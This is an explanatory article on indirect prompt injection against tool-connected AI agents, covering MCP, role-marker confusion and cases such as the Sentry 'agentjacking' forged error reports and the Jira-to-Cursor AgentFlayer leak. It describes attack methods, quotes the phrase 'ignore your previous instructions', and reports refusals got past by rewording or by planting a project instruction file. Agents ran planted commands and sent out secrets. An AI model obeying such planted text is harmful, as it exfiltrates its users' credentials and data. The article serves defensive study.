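# Untrusted input in tool-connected AI workflows: how a ticket, an error report or an email can carry instructions to an AI agent

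## How text from outside reaches a model through its tools

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model. The attacker writes instructions into something the model will read, such as a web page or a bug report, and the model acts on them as though its user had asked. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with the user. The attack matters most for *agents*, which are language models that run in a loop, choosing actions and reading the results until a task is complete. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can send a message or change a file, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer.

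Companies now connect agents to issue trackers, mailboxes and error monitors, all of which collect text from outside. In the compromise of Cline, an AI coding tool, a chain of events that began with an issue title ended in a published software package. One view of such incidents is that an agent is exposed through everything it reads, including text from trustworthy integrations. The other is that the fault lies with a single careless or malicious integration, which is what people naturally look for when something goes wrong. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how outside text reaches a model.

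### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or send an email. A developer turns it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software and giving it a list of *tools*: functions such as "search the code" or "post a comment", each with a name, a description and the arguments it needs. When the model's output takes the form of a request for one of these functions, that request is a *tool call*. One turn of the loop goes like this:

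1. The software assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model receives at that step: the operator's instructions, the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the results of earlier tool calls.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call.
3. If it produced a tool call, the software runs the function.
4. The software adds the result to the end of the context, and the model reads everything again.

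Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, put this into a compact notation. They write the history at step t as Hₜ, a list of messages that each have a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and some content. If the tool returns a result oₜ, then

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ · (tool, oₜ)

where the dot means "followed by". The new history is the old history plus the tool result. In their definition oₜ can be any finite string, and the basic loop contains no safety check between the tool's output and the history.

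Tool results also stay in the history. Unless the software trims the context, a ticket the agent fetched at step two is still there at step nine, when the model writes a public comment. So a planted instruction can take effect later, and it can involve tools unrelated to the one that delivered it.

### What a connected tool delivers

Some tools are functions on the developer's own machine, but many belong to outside services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to these services. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom connection, a problem described in Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Now the operator of an issue tracker, for example, can publish an *MCP server*, a program that exposes the tracker's functions in a standard format. The agent's software contains a client that communicates with the server.

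*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes how a tool call works. The client requests a list of tools from the server, which returns their names, descriptions and argument formats. The model picks a tool, and the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server. The server returns a result, often a block of text, which the client passes to the model. The specification recommends that the client also pass on error messages from failed tools so that the model can try again.

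A result can carry optional notes on its intended audience, its priority and when it was last modified, but none of these notes identifies who wrote the text. When an agent fetches a ticket, even a trustworthy, bug-free MCP server for the tracker returns whatever the ticket's author typed.

The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs and recommends that clients validate results before the model sees them. It is unclear how to do this for prose, since a check that a ticket's body is a string will pass any string. The specification also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but nobody is watching an agent that handles tickets overnight. Developers who build on the standard have to implement all of this themselves. The Model Context Protocol overview states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

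### One sequence of tokens

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a benchmark of indirect injection attacks, divides an agent's context into four parts: the system's and developer's rules, the authorised user's request, the agent's own messages and proposed actions, and observations from the environment, such as emails, web pages and tool outputs. It treats the rules and the request as trusted and everything that outsiders supply as untrusted.

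The four parts are separate only on the developer's side. Before the model runs, the software converts them into one sequence of *tokens*, the word fragments that a model processes. To keep some structure, the software inserts role markers, special tokens that show where the system's text ends and the user's begins, or that label a passage as tool output. Based on these markers, the model is supposed to give the system's text priority over the user's and treat tool output as information rather than instructions.

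The markers influence a model because developers train it to rank instructions by role, but no mechanism in the model stops a sentence inside a tool result from working as an instruction. In *LLMON*, a paper from IBM Research, Hind, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) contrast this with ordinary computing, where programming languages and operating systems keep instructions and data apart. They write that chat templates with system, user and assistant roles do not reliably enforce this separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

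*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how far models rely on role markers in practice. The researchers wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because only the markers differed between copies, the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect on the activations. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user markers instead, those passages still scored 85 per cent as reasoning and only 2 per cent as user text.

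So the model's internal representation of who is speaking depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the label. This confusion seems to matter in real attacks too. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. These measurements require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers cannot repeat them on closed commercial models, which may be more resistant.

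### From direct to indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Most early cases were *direct*, meaning that the user wrote text that overrode the developer's instructions, for example to make a chatbot reveal its hidden prompt. The harm was limited because the attacker and the user were the same person.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examines attacks in which the attacker is someone other than the user. Once an application retrieves web pages or reads email, an attacker can plant instructions in that text and wait for the application to read them. The paper named this *indirect* prompt injection and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

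The researchers built test applications on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, and gave them tools for web search, email, an address book and a simple memory. In one demonstration, planted text in an incoming email made the application send the same text to the user's contacts, so it could spread from mailbox to mailbox. In another, the application saved part of the planted text to its memory. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation, and then it followed the planted instructions again.

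These applications worked on prepared content and did not interact with real systems. The researchers also tested a live system, Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in the user's browser. Instructions in a part of the page that the browser does not display steered it. Bing Chat's filter ended the conversation when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it did not react when the same kind of text came from a page.

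The attack worked less well against GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Text planted in a software package could influence Copilot's suggestions, but the effect was fragile and much weaker in larger applications. Greshake and colleagues showed that the attack was possible across several kinds of application, but they did not measure how often it works, and the models they used are long out of date.

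Planted instructions have since become an ordinary part of the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two services that scan internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. About 70 per cent were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Site operators had placed about four in five of those in the main web crawl, and common aims across the whole collection included detecting AI crawlers and telling them to leave the content alone, so most were probably not attempts at theft. An agent that reads the web will come across text addressed to it even if nobody is targeting its owner.

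### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection, in programs that use the language SQL to query databases. Suppose a website takes the text a visitor types in a search box and inserts it into a SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a search term can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the entire database. Developers can prevent this with a *parameterised query*, in which the program sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. Because the command and the text arrive separately, the database treats the text as a value even if it contains SQL.

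In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but a language model uses every token in its context the same way, to predict the next one, so it has no separate slot for untrusted text. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application. The model has no built-in way to treat that text differently from the recruiter's own request.

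He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. *ASIDE* (2025) agrees that current architectures lack a built-in way to tell instructions from data, but it proposes one, in which data tokens get a different internal representation from instruction tokens before the model processes either. Hind and colleagues want a markup language that labels each span of text so that software can refuse to execute anything outside an instruction span. If work of this kind succeeded at scale, it would weaken his conclusion, but for now the conclusion applies to the models that companies connect to their trackers.

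### The confused deputy

David C prefers an older comparison, the *confused deputy*, which is a program misled into using its authority by someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay in which Hardy recalled a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable form) at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to overwrite that file, though the user did not, so it wrote the output there and the billing data was lost.

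The compiler's code all worked as intended. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, with no way to keep them apart. He proposed attaching the authority to the file reference itself. A user who wanted output in a certain file would then have to give the compiler the right to write there, which he could do only if he had that right himself.

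An agent is a deputy in the same position as the compiler, but its problem is harder because any sentence in its context can make it go wrong, not just a file name. The model also has to work out from the text who it is acting for. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent has, and asking whether the organisation could accept that. The answer depends on the agent's permissions, so the following example states them explicitly.

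### An example pipeline

Imagine a small software company that wants customer complaints to turn into repairs with little human effort. It builds a pipeline of five parts.

| Part | What it takes in | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback form | Anything a visitor types; no login | Pass the message to the filing model | Anything else |
| Filing model | One message at a time | Create a ticket with a title, a summary, a category and the original message | Search, comment or change existing tickets |
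| Issue tracker | Tickets, comments and labels from employees and from the pipeline's own accounts | Show tickets and comments to the public; start the triage agent when a ticket arrives | Accept posts directly from the public |
| Triage agent | Tickets and comments, the company's private code, its internal documents | Post public comments; set labels, including "ready" | Edit code, run programs or open web pages |
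| Coding agent | Tickets with the label "ready", their comments, the private code | Edit a separate copy of the code, run commands and tests, download packages from the internet, propose its changes for review | Add its changes to the product without an employee's approval |

The filing model runs once per message and has no loop, so it is not an agent. The triage agent reaches the tracker, the code and the documents through three MCP servers, none of them malicious. The coding agent works on a machine that also holds a password for the company's test database, because some of the tests need it. Each part has one account with one set of permissions, which stays the same no matter who wrote the message at the start of the chain.

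On an ordinary day, a customer uses the form to report that the spreadsheet export comes out empty whenever her date range runs from December into January. The filing model gives the ticket a sensible title, categorises it as a bug, writes a one-line summary and copies her message underneath. The ticket appears in the tracker under the pipeline's own account name.

The triage agent's context starts with the company's triage instructions and a one-line task naming the new ticket. The agent's first tool call fetches the ticket, and the software adds the text to the context. The second searches the private code for the export function and returns several source files. The third searches the internal documents and returns an engineer's note about an earlier calendar bug. The context now contains a stranger's message, private source code and an internal document, all labelled as tool output, and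 the agent's next action will write to a page that anyone can read. The agent posts a short comment thanking the customer and confirming the bug, then sets the label to "ready".

The coding agent reads the customer's message and the triage agent's comment in the ticket. It finds a comparison that checks the month but not the year, corrects it, runs the tests and proposes the change. The next morning, an engineer reads the few changed lines and approves them. She has no particular reason to open the original message. By then, three models have had that message in their context, and the last of them could run commands on a machine with a database password.

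## Who can write what a connected agent reads

An *entry point* is any place where an outsider can write text that later reaches an agent's context. The most obvious one in the example is the feedback form, which the company deliberately opened to strangers. Its coding agent also reads the documentation inside packages that it downloads from the internet, and strangers wrote that too. A company that connects a few tools to an agent usually ends up with more entry points than it planned.

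The table shows the common inputs in their usual set-up. GitHub is a widely used host for software projects. On GitHub, an *issue* is a ticket, a *repository* holds a project's files, and a *pull request* is a proposed change to those files, with a title and a description.

| Entry point | Who can write there | Account needed | Does a person see the same text? | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
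| Issue titles, bodies and comments | On a public project, anyone | A free account with the host | Yes, if someone opens the issue | Automatically, if new issues start the agent; otherwise when a developer asks |
| Markup that the page does not display | Anyone who can write the visible text around it | Same as for the visible text | No | Together with the visible text |
| Support email | Anyone who has the address | Any email account | Mostly, though formatted mail can hide text | Often automatically, on arrival |
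| Web forms that create customer records | Any visitor | None | Yes, if someone opens the record | Usually when an employee asks about the record |
| Error reports | Anyone who copies a key from the website's code | None | Yes, though few people read every report | Usually when a developer asks |
| Pull-request titles and descriptions | On a public project, anyone | A free account with the host | Yes, apart from hidden markup | Often automatically, before any person |
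| Repository files | Project members, outside contributors, authors of packages the project uses | Write access, or a free account to propose a change | Yes in principle, but nobody reads every file | Instruction files automatically; other files as the task requires |
| Calendar invitations | Often anyone who has the person's email address | Any email account | Yes, though people rarely open a long description | Usually when the user asks about upcoming meetings |
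| Web pages | The site's operator and anyone the site allows to post | None, or an account on the site | Not always | When a search or a link leads there |

A company can close some of these channels to outsiders, but that makes them less useful. A support address that accepted mail only from known customers would turn away new ones, and an error monitor that refused reports from visitors' browsers would miss many of the website's errors.

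### Issues and pull requests

Requiring an account stops almost nobody from posting on a public project, since registering takes a few minutes. It matters more whether a person reads the text before the agent does. A developer who reads an issue before asking an agent about it at least has a chance to notice something odd. Many projects skip that step by using a *workflow*, a job that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in a repository, to start an agent as soon as an issue or pull request arrives.

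Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes a pull request with a tidy bug report in its description. A bot reads the description first, takes some commands from it, gets approval to run them and posts the output on the thread. The project's maintainer reads the exchange the next morning. Elad Meged of the security company Novee tried this sequence on three AI vendors' repositories, using the vendors' default settings, and Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets.

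Checking text before an agent reads it helps only if the screen shows everything the agent will receive. GitHub issues can contain HTML comments, which are notes in the markup that GitHub doesn't display. In the RoguePilot attack, which Orca Security published in February 2026, the planted instructions were in such a comment. A developer who opened a Codespace (GitHub's online workspace for editing code) from that issue saw an ordinary description of a problem. GitHub's assistant, Copilot, automatically received the whole text as its opening prompt, although the developer had not asked it anything. It followed the hidden instructions and leaked an access token for the repository.

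Instructions planted in web pages are also usually hidden. Khodayari and colleagues found 4,608 in ordinary page elements, where a reader might expect to see them, in addition to those in parts of a page that browsers never display. When the researchers loaded those pages, only 236 of the 4,608 were visible. About a third had disappeared since the crawl, and nearly all the rest were hidden, most often because the text was the same colour as its background, lay underneath something else or sat outside the visible area.

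### Mailboxes, calendars and forms

Anyone who knows an email address can write to it. Spam filters block some messages, but a polite message with one odd paragraph doesn't look much like spam and may get through. An assistant that sorts a support mailbox reads each message as it arrives, and the message may then become a developer's ticket, which a different agent will read. Outsiders can also send calendar invitations. In many set-ups, an invitation appears in the calendar before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant asked about tomorrow's meetings will also fetch that invitation's title and description.

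A web form turns a stranger's words into a record in the company's own database. Noma Security's ForcedLeak attack (2025) used a web form that feeds sales enquiries into Salesforce, a system for managing customer records. The researchers typed instructions into the form's description field, which had no effect until an employee asked Salesforce's agent, Agentforce, to deal with the enquiry. The agent then gathered other customer data and sent it to a web address that the researchers controlled. The employee would have had little reason to think of the enquiry as a message from outside, because it was a record in the company's own system.

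### Repository files and web pages

Unlike a comment, a change to a repository's files normally needs a maintainer's approval. But an agent that reviews a pull request reads the proposed files before anyone has approved them, and an agent that works on a project may open files from any outside package the project uses.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor look for an instruction file at the start of each session and treat its contents as trusted guidance. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish article on Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, describes an intruder who was using Claude Code to break into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies. Claude at first refused to take part, so the intruder put instructions about penetration testing into the file, and Claude adopted them in all later sessions. Over 34 sessions, the intruder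 typed 1,088 commands, which led the AI to carry out 5,317 commands.

The intruder was working around the safeguards on his own agent, so this was not indirect injection. But it suggests what a stranger could achieve by getting a similar file into someone else's project. A pull request can also include settings files, some of which could start programs until the vendor fixed the flaws.

Anyone can publish a web page, but an attacker may prefer to write on a page that already has readers. Site operators placed most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in their main crawl. Another 17.6 per cent were in material that outsiders supplied to platforms, such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and 1.8 per cent were in comments and other user posts. Planted instructions were generally less common on the ten thousand most popular sites, although job listings and shops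 had higher rates even near the top of the ranking. An agent that visits only well-known sites will therefore encounter fewer planted instructions, but it can still read some written by strangers.

### The Sentry case

Sentry is a service that collects error reports, which are generated by programs and usually read by engineers. When a page on a company's website fails in a visitor's browser, code in the page sends Sentry a description of what went wrong. The code needs a key to do this, called a Data Source Name (DSN). Because the code runs on the visitor's computer, any visitor can read the key and use it to send Sentry a report they wrote themselves.

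Sentry knows this and documents the key as safe to publish. Whoever holds it can add reports to a project but can't read anything there. That was reasonable when only engineers read the reports, because a forged one could do little worse than waste their time.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), a post dated 9 June, showed what changes when the reader is a coding agent. Tenet calls the attack "agentjacking". It has five steps:

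1. The attacker copies the DSN from the code of the target's website.
2. The attacker uses it to send Sentry a false error report. Sentry asks for no login, and the sender decides what the report contains.
3. The report includes a section that claims to give the resolution of the error, with headings and code blocks that match Sentry's own template.
4. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, and the false report comes with them.
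5. The agent runs the command in the false section, on the developer's machine and with the developer's permissions.

In Tenet's tests, the command downloaded and ran a package that Tenet controlled. An attacker's package could have collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* lists Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex among the agents that Tenet hijacked.

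Tenet also told the agents in their system prompts to treat tool output as untrusted, but they ran the code anyway. The forged report looks like a step in a diagnosis. In an interview with TechSpective (2026), Tenet's Barak Sternberg said people wrongly imagine these attacks as commands for the agent to forget its instructions. He thinks the agent treats the fix as the conclusion of its own investigation, so it doesn't apply a warning about external data.

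This is an interpretation of the agents' behavior, and Tenet did not examine the models' internals in its tests. It fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends much more on a passage's style than on its label. A report in Sentry's style would then seem to the model to come from Sentry, whatever the system prompt had said about tool output in general.

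#### What Tenet's numbers count

Tenet published three figures, and each counts something different.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2,388 organisations | Organisations with a public DSN that would accept a forged report | Whether they use a coding agent, and whether it reads from Sentry |
| More than 100 | Agents that acted on an injected report | How many different organisations they belonged to |
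| 85 per cent | Success rate against injected errors, across several coding agents | The number of attempts |

Tenet did not show that an attacker could take over an agent at each of the 2,388 organisations. The attack does nothing at an organisation where engineers read the error reports themselves instead of having an agent do it, even though its key is public too.

The figure of 100 is stronger evidence, because Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes the targets as real-world, and Tenet's post mentions confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. But Tenet's post counts agents, while Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that assistants at more than 100 organisations ran the test package, among them a technology company worth about $250 billion.

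The Hacker News (2026) gives the 85 per cent success rate alongside tests on more than 100 organisations, but does not say how many error reports Tenet injected or how many of them an agent fetched. Even if an attack succeeds 85 per cent of the time once an agent has read the report, it can still fail often in practice because no developer asks the agent about that error.

All three figures come from Tenet, a company that sells security for AI agents. Its commercial launch followed the research in the same month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This is a reason to be careful with Tenet's broader claims, though not to doubt that the attack works. Tenet claims in the title of its post that nothing catches the attack, but a developer whose agent asks before running each command would see the malicious command on the screen and could refuse it. According to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding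 Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*, it was unclear whether any real attacker had used the method.

#### Whose fault was it?

According to The Next Web, Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and did not fix the underlying cause. It added a filter for a single string from Tenet's demonstration, but an attacker can get past that filter by writing something else.

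Sternberg told TechSpective that he doesn't disagree with Sentry's answer, but he doesn't think it excuses anyone. Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent session once the data leaves its server. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, doesn't know enough about each customer's business to tell a legitimate package from a malicious one. Sternberg compares this to the early years of cloud computing, before vendors and customers had settled who was responsible for what.

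No part clearly malfunctioned. The key allowed someone to submit a report, as intended. Sentry stored the report, and the MCP server returned it when the agent requested unresolved errors. The agent, not Sentry's server, then ran the command, using access to the developer's terminal that it had for other work.

The MCP specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but Sentry's server passed on the attacker's headings and code blocks in a form that looked like Sentry's own advice. Sentry could reasonably be asked at least to strip that formatting or clearly mark which fields came from outside. Either change would have made the forgery cruder and the attack harder. The attacker's words would still have reached the model, because an agent can't repair a fault without reading the error message that describes it.

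TechSpective names Cloudflare and Datadog as two more companies whose public keys let any website send in its own errors. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes Tenet's later research, which goes beyond developers' machines to an attack in which an organisation's own agents reroute its email and web traffic around the firewall. Tenet says half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, which is again the vendor's own estimate.

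### Malicious integrations

Some integrations are themselves malicious. An MCP server supplies the descriptions of its own tools, and the model reads these before it calls any tool. A dishonest publisher can therefore put instructions in a description, an attack called *tool poisoning*. The publisher can also hide harmful code in the server. If the server runs on the publisher's machines, the publisher can change it later without the user noticing.

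Ox Security, another vendor, looked for this kind of problem in 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. These included packages from two large software registries (npm and PyPI), MCP servers, and agent skills, which are bundles of instructions that a user installs to teach an agent a task. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of Ox's report, *Plug and Pray*, 22 per cent of the MCP servers that Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, while 16 per cent had code that ran on installation or import. Among flagged skills, the figures were 26 per cent and zero.

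These are shares of the components that Ox had already flagged, so they don't mean that one MCP server in five is poisoned. In these two collections, a planted instruction was a more common sign of trouble than code that runs at installation. Ox also found that 82 per cent were malicious in the first version it observed, so most of these publishers did not build up trust with an honest tool and then corrupt it.

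Check Point's figure for MCP servers is higher but measures something different. According to ETN, the company found security problems in 40 per cent of the 10,000 servers it examined. The figure does not separate programming mistakes from malice, and it does not count planted instructions.

Ox recommends that companies ask who controls a tool, whether they can verify the code it runs, and whether they will know when that code changes. These questions are useful for catching a poisoned server, and removing the server ends the attack, but they help much less against agentjacking. An integration from a reputable company, running the code the company published, can pass all three checks and still deliver a forged report written by a stranger. The three MCP servers in the example pipeline would also pass, and the triage agent would still read whatever visitors typed into the feedback form.

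### How often planted instructions turn up

Demonstrations show that an entry point works, but not how often it is used. The web measurement by Khodayari and colleagues comes closest to a count. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, most of them variations on "ignore your previous instructions". The search and the two scanning services together produced 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, such as tutorials that quote an attack to explain it, so two reviewers sorted the matches by hand, grouping those with the same context, and confirmed about half.

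In the Common Crawl part alone, 9,676 of 1.2 billion addresses held a planted instruction, or about eight pages in a million. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95 per cent of all instances. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained the planted text at that time.

The researchers also sorted the instructions by aim, and one instruction could have several.

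| Aim | Instances, out of 15,387 |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted content from reuse | 4,093 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 |
| Improving the reputation of a product, site or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting data | 13 |

A further 2,632 instances told the model to do something else without any clear purpose. The 13 attempts to extract data were spread over ten sites, and nine of them targeted only the model's system prompt. An agent browsing the open web is therefore far more likely to encounter a site owner's protest against scraping than an attempt to steal data. The few attempts at data theft were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, which often have access to user data and internal systems.

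The count is a lower limit and probably misses many of the more dangerous attacks. A search for known phrases misses instructions in other languages and anything worded in a new way. It would probably also miss text like Tenet's forged report, which imitated a diagnosis and did not need to tell the agent to ignore anything. A site can also show planted text only to AI agents and serve the crawler a clean page.

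The number of malicious injections on the web may be rising. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis of Common Crawl that reported 32 per cent more of them in February 2026 than in November 2025. This figure does not show how common they are on the web as a whole.

Both studies measured public web pages, which are only the last row in the table of entry points. Common Crawl under-represents material behind a login and excludes a company's support mailbox, customer records and error monitor. An attacker targeting one company's agent has little reason to leave instructions on a random page and wait, because he can write to the support address or copy the error monitor's key from the company's website and use it to send an error report.

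## How user text gains trust on its way through a ticket pipeline

Suppose the next visitor, unlike the customer whose export came out empty, is dishonest. He uses the same form to complain about slow exports and adds a paragraph that reads like a technical note for whoever does the repair. An agent that followed the note would read the test database's password and send it to an outside address. The message has no authority when it arrives, but by the time the coding agent reads it, it looks like part of a task the company has approved.

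### One message, hop by hop

The form's software has a better record of the message than any later step in the pipeline will. It can log the time and that the text came through a public page without a login, but it can't identify the author. It passes only the text to the filing model.

The filing model turns the message into a ticket, and the tracker lists the pipeline's account as the author. That account did create the ticket, but an anonymous user wrote the text, and no field on the ticket shows this. Because the tracker doesn't accept posts from the public, the developer of the next component could reasonably assume that everything in it comes from inside the company.

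The triage agent fetches the ticket, searches the code and finds that exports are slow. It posts a comment confirming the fault and, if it trusts the technical note, recommends the step it describes. The comment's author field shows the triage agent's account, and a reader can't tell which parts the agent worked out from the code and which it took from the stranger. The agent then sets the label to "ready".

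The coding agent receives a ticket that one company account filed, another confirmed and somebody labeled for work. The ticket still contains the stranger's message, along with a recommendation that reads as the company's own. The company meant the label to show that a fault was worth fixing, but in practice it applies to everything in the ticket, including the message and the recommendation.

The next morning, an engineer reviews the change proposed by the coding agent. If the agent followed the note, the password left the machine during the repair, and the changed lines may show no trace of the leak.

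### From a support email to a developer's editor

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a common arrangement in which an email to a company's support address becomes a ticket in Zendesk, a customer support service. The company's software then automatically copies the ticket into Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker. A developer who has connected the coding agent Cursor to Jira can then ask it to deal with the ticket. According to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025), Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published the AgentFlayer demonstration on 1 August 2025.

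Simakov's tests began with the Jira ticket, so they cover only the last step, from the ticket to the agent. She did not test the email route, which is based on how companies normally link the two products. She used Cursor's auto-run mode, in which the agent makes tool calls without asking for approval each time. In her first ticket, she openly asked for the secret keys in the project's repository. Cursor refused, and its visible reasoning included a statement that it should not expose sensitive data. She then replaced the word for the secret with a harmless everyday noun and described what the secret looked like. Cursor searched the repository, found an access token and sent it out.

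A second test targeted files outside the project. Simakov put dummy cloud credentials in her own user folder and switched on a Cursor setting that protects external files, but the setting did not stop the agent from reading them. Cursor rejected several attempts but complied when the request was encoded and presented as background for troubleshooting. It then prepared a web request with the credentials in the address. Auto-run was off at that point as a precaution, so the web request waited for approval.

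The stolen data could also travel back along the pipeline. If the company copies Jira comments back to Zendesk, an agent that posts a secret as a comment has in effect sent it to the customer. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which sorts known attacks by the number of stages they complete, classes this one as lateral movement, an attacker's spread from one system to the next. It counts this as the only attack on a coding assistant to reach five stages.

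Zenity Labs gave no success rate. Willison (2025) writes in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* that Cursor obeys "at least some of the time". That is enough for an attacker who can send more than one email, but it is weak evidence of how a newer model would behave.

Cursor's team replied that this was a known issue. They advised users to review each MCP server before installing it and to use only servers that access trusted content. The Jira server would pass that review, and most developers would trust the content of their own tracker. Willison thinks the advice is hard to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) had described the same weakness in June, in a case where an employee asked an AI to summarise a ticket and it acted on text written by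 an outsider.

### Checking the sender

An obvious remedy is to let only trusted people start an agent. Anthropic took this approach with its Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code in a repository's workflows to review changes or label issues. Because the action can change code by default, its permission check was supposed to let only users with write access to the repository start it.

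*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a hole in that check. A *GitHub App* is a program that acts on GitHub under its own account. The check let every such account through without looking at its permissions, which seems reasonable only for apps that a repository's administrators have installed. Anyone can create an app, install it on their own repository and use it to open an issue on any public repository, even one that has never installed it. That issue would start the workflow, and Claude would read the attacker's text as if a trusted colleague had sent it. One of the action's two modes also checked that the sender was human, but the mode that ran automated jobs such as triage did not.

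RyotaK planted text that looked like an error message, and Claude Code ran the commands in it to try to recover from the error. An attacker could use this to copy credentials into the public issue and exchange them for write access to the repository. The action's own repository ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that used it. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing apps by default. The post followed on 1 June.

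RyotaK also found an attack that stricter rules about senders would not have stopped. The attacker used a triage workflow open to everyone to get permission to edit issues, waited for a trusted user to open an issue mentioning Claude, and rewrote it before Claude fetched it. The sender check passed because a trusted user had opened the issue, but Claude read the attacker's text. Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments edited after the workflow starts.

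Neither fix would help the example pipeline, where nobody forges a sender or edits a ticket. A sender check in front of the coding agent would approve every ticket because the company owns the account that files them. It would also approve an issue that contains a customer's email pasted in by an employee, because it checks who started the agent, not who wrote the text.

### Whether a summary cleans the text

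The attack would end at the filing step if the model left the technical note out of its summary and the company stopped copying the original message into the ticket.

Some models drop planted instructions. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a unique random string in each planted instruction and tracked whether an agent read it, saved it to memory, passed it on and finally acted on the instruction. The task was always to summarise a document and send the result. Claude models removed the string from their summaries, and none of 164 attacks on them succeeded. GPT-4o-mini passed the string on intact, and 53 per cent of attacks succeeded. DeepSeek's model resisted every attack that came through memory but followed every one that came through tool results.

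Wang also paired different models, with one writing notes and the other acting on them. When Claude Haiku wrote the notes, no planted string reached memory. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them and Claude Haiku read them, Haiku carried out the instruction in two of three runs. Three runs are too few to establish a rate, but the result suggests that a model may leave planted instructions out of its own notes and still follow them in notes another model wrote. A company that uses a cheap model for filing and a better one for coding has the same risky arrangement.

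The planted instructions in these tests were blunt, and the method tracks a literal string, so a summary that kept the request in other words would count as clean. In another experiment, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 31 per cent success rate for instructions that travel in messages between agents. It also cites Lee and Tiwari's 2024 work on self-replicating instructions, which a compromised agent passes to every agent it communicates with.

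Even when a summary contains no command, it can lose the fact that a claim came from a stranger. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of customer-service histories containing the same claim, which the user stated in one version and which came only from a source without the user's authority, such as a third-party report, in the other. Seven models then turned the histories into stored notes, using seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, at least some notes made an unauthorised claim look like the user's own fact or decision. The remaining combination avoided this only because it left out every such claim.

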